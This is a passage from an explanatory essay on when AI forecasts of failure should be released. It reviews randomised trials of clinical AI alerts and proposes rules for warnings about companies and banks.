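Staggered release answers more of the objection to withholding forecasts. Hospitals or regions receive the forecasts in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. If the operator can't start everywhere at once, some places would have to wait anyway. This won't work for going-concern warnings where the rules already require them, but it would suit a new AI forecasting service.

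### What trials of prediction tools have found

A hospital trial of 15,965 patients tested whether AI warnings change outcomes. The AI used each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate their risk of death. For a randomly chosen group, the patient's doctor received the AI's report and a warning if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of this group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review. Among patients the AI rated as high-risk, the death rate was 31% lower for those whose doctors received warnings.

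These forecasts of death were self-defeating, and they saved about seven lives per 1,000 patients.

A similar tool, which used electrocardiograms to find patients whose hearts pump too little blood, made no detectable difference to death rates. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports death rates of 4.3% with the tool and 4.5% without it. Doctors ordered heart ultrasounds for about 17% of patients in each group. The tool therefore doesn't seem to have led to more investigation, which may explain why death rates were similar.

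Trials of alerts for sudden kidney damage show why random assignment matters. Seven of ten non-randomised trials found that the alerts helped patients, according to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, but randomised trials were less favourable. One, published in 2021, found higher death rates with alerts in non-teaching hospitals. That result covers only some of the trial's hospitals, so it may be partly due to chance. Monitoring the alerts' accuracy would not have revealed the difference in death rates.

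*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts led to more specialist consultations and more dialysis, and kidney damage worsened in fewer patients, but deaths did not fall. A warning can therefore change treatment considerably without reducing deaths.

The people at highest risk don't always benefit most from a warning. The first randomised trial of kidney alerts, with about 1,200 patients in each group, found no overall benefit. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes a later analysis of the same data, which suggested that alerts might most help patients whose kidney damage developed slowly, including older patients and women. Doctors may already have noticed the faster cases. Similarly, a warning about a company probably helps most when lenders haven't yet seen the trouble and managers still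 have time to act.

### Rules for releasing a warning

Before any trial is complete, forecasters also have to decide how to release warnings. Auditing suggests some rules, but these are inferences from how warnings seem to work, and nobody appears to have tested them in a trial of public forecasts about companies or banks.

The company or its supervisor should probably see the warning before the public does. Auditors already discuss their doubts with managers before publishing, which gives the managers time to find money. An AI forecaster could give a bank and its regulator a few days' notice. The notice period should be short and fixed because insiders could use it to move their own money. The bank should not be able to block publication. The forecaster should keep the original figure on file. Otherwise, the evidence would omit banks that found new funding during the notice period, just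 as it omits companies rescued before an auditor's report.

A warning should come with a remedy if one exists. Medicine offers some indirect evidence for this. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* notes that randomised studies of hospital early-warning scores have found no clear benefit, and argues that a score must give staff new information they can act on. But a remedy doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. In a staggered trial described in *Care Bundle for Acute Kidney Injury in Cardiac Patients*, hospitals recognised kidney damage more often, gave more care and discharged patients sooner, but deaths within 30 days did not fall.

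For a bank, the remedy might be an emergency loan that the central bank announces with the forecast, so that depositors have less reason to run. But the forecaster shouldn't hold back a warning until somebody agrees to pay for a rescue, because that may never happen.

Some loan covenants let a lender demand repayment as soon as an auditor issues a going-concern warning. Contracts should not let a forecast trigger such a demand automatically. They could instead require the lender to review the company's cash and plans first. This would also remove one of the sudden jumps that can make it impossible for any single forecast to be correct. But lenders would lose some protection and might charge every borrower more. A required review would also do little good if it bound only one lender and the others could collect first.

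These rules reduce the harm a warning does, but silence can also do harm. Suppose that without a warning, new lenders would lend to a company and lose $6 million if it failed. A warning would stop them from lending but raise the risk of failure by five percentage points, and failure would cost existing creditors and staff $20 million. On average, the warning would cost existing creditors and staff $1 million, while silence would cost new lenders $6 million times the risk of failure without a warning. The warning would therefore do less damage than silence if that risk is above about 17%, or above about 3% if the warning raised it by only one point.

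When to warn therefore depends heavily on the size of the inducement effect, which is still very uncertain for auditors' warnings. A company that fails after a warning can blame the forecaster, but lenders whom a warning would have protected may never find out that a forecast existed. So a forecaster worried about complaints will tend to stay silent too often. A regulator could counter this by requiring forecasters to keep a record of every withheld warning and disclose it after a fixed period, once it can no longer affect the outcome.
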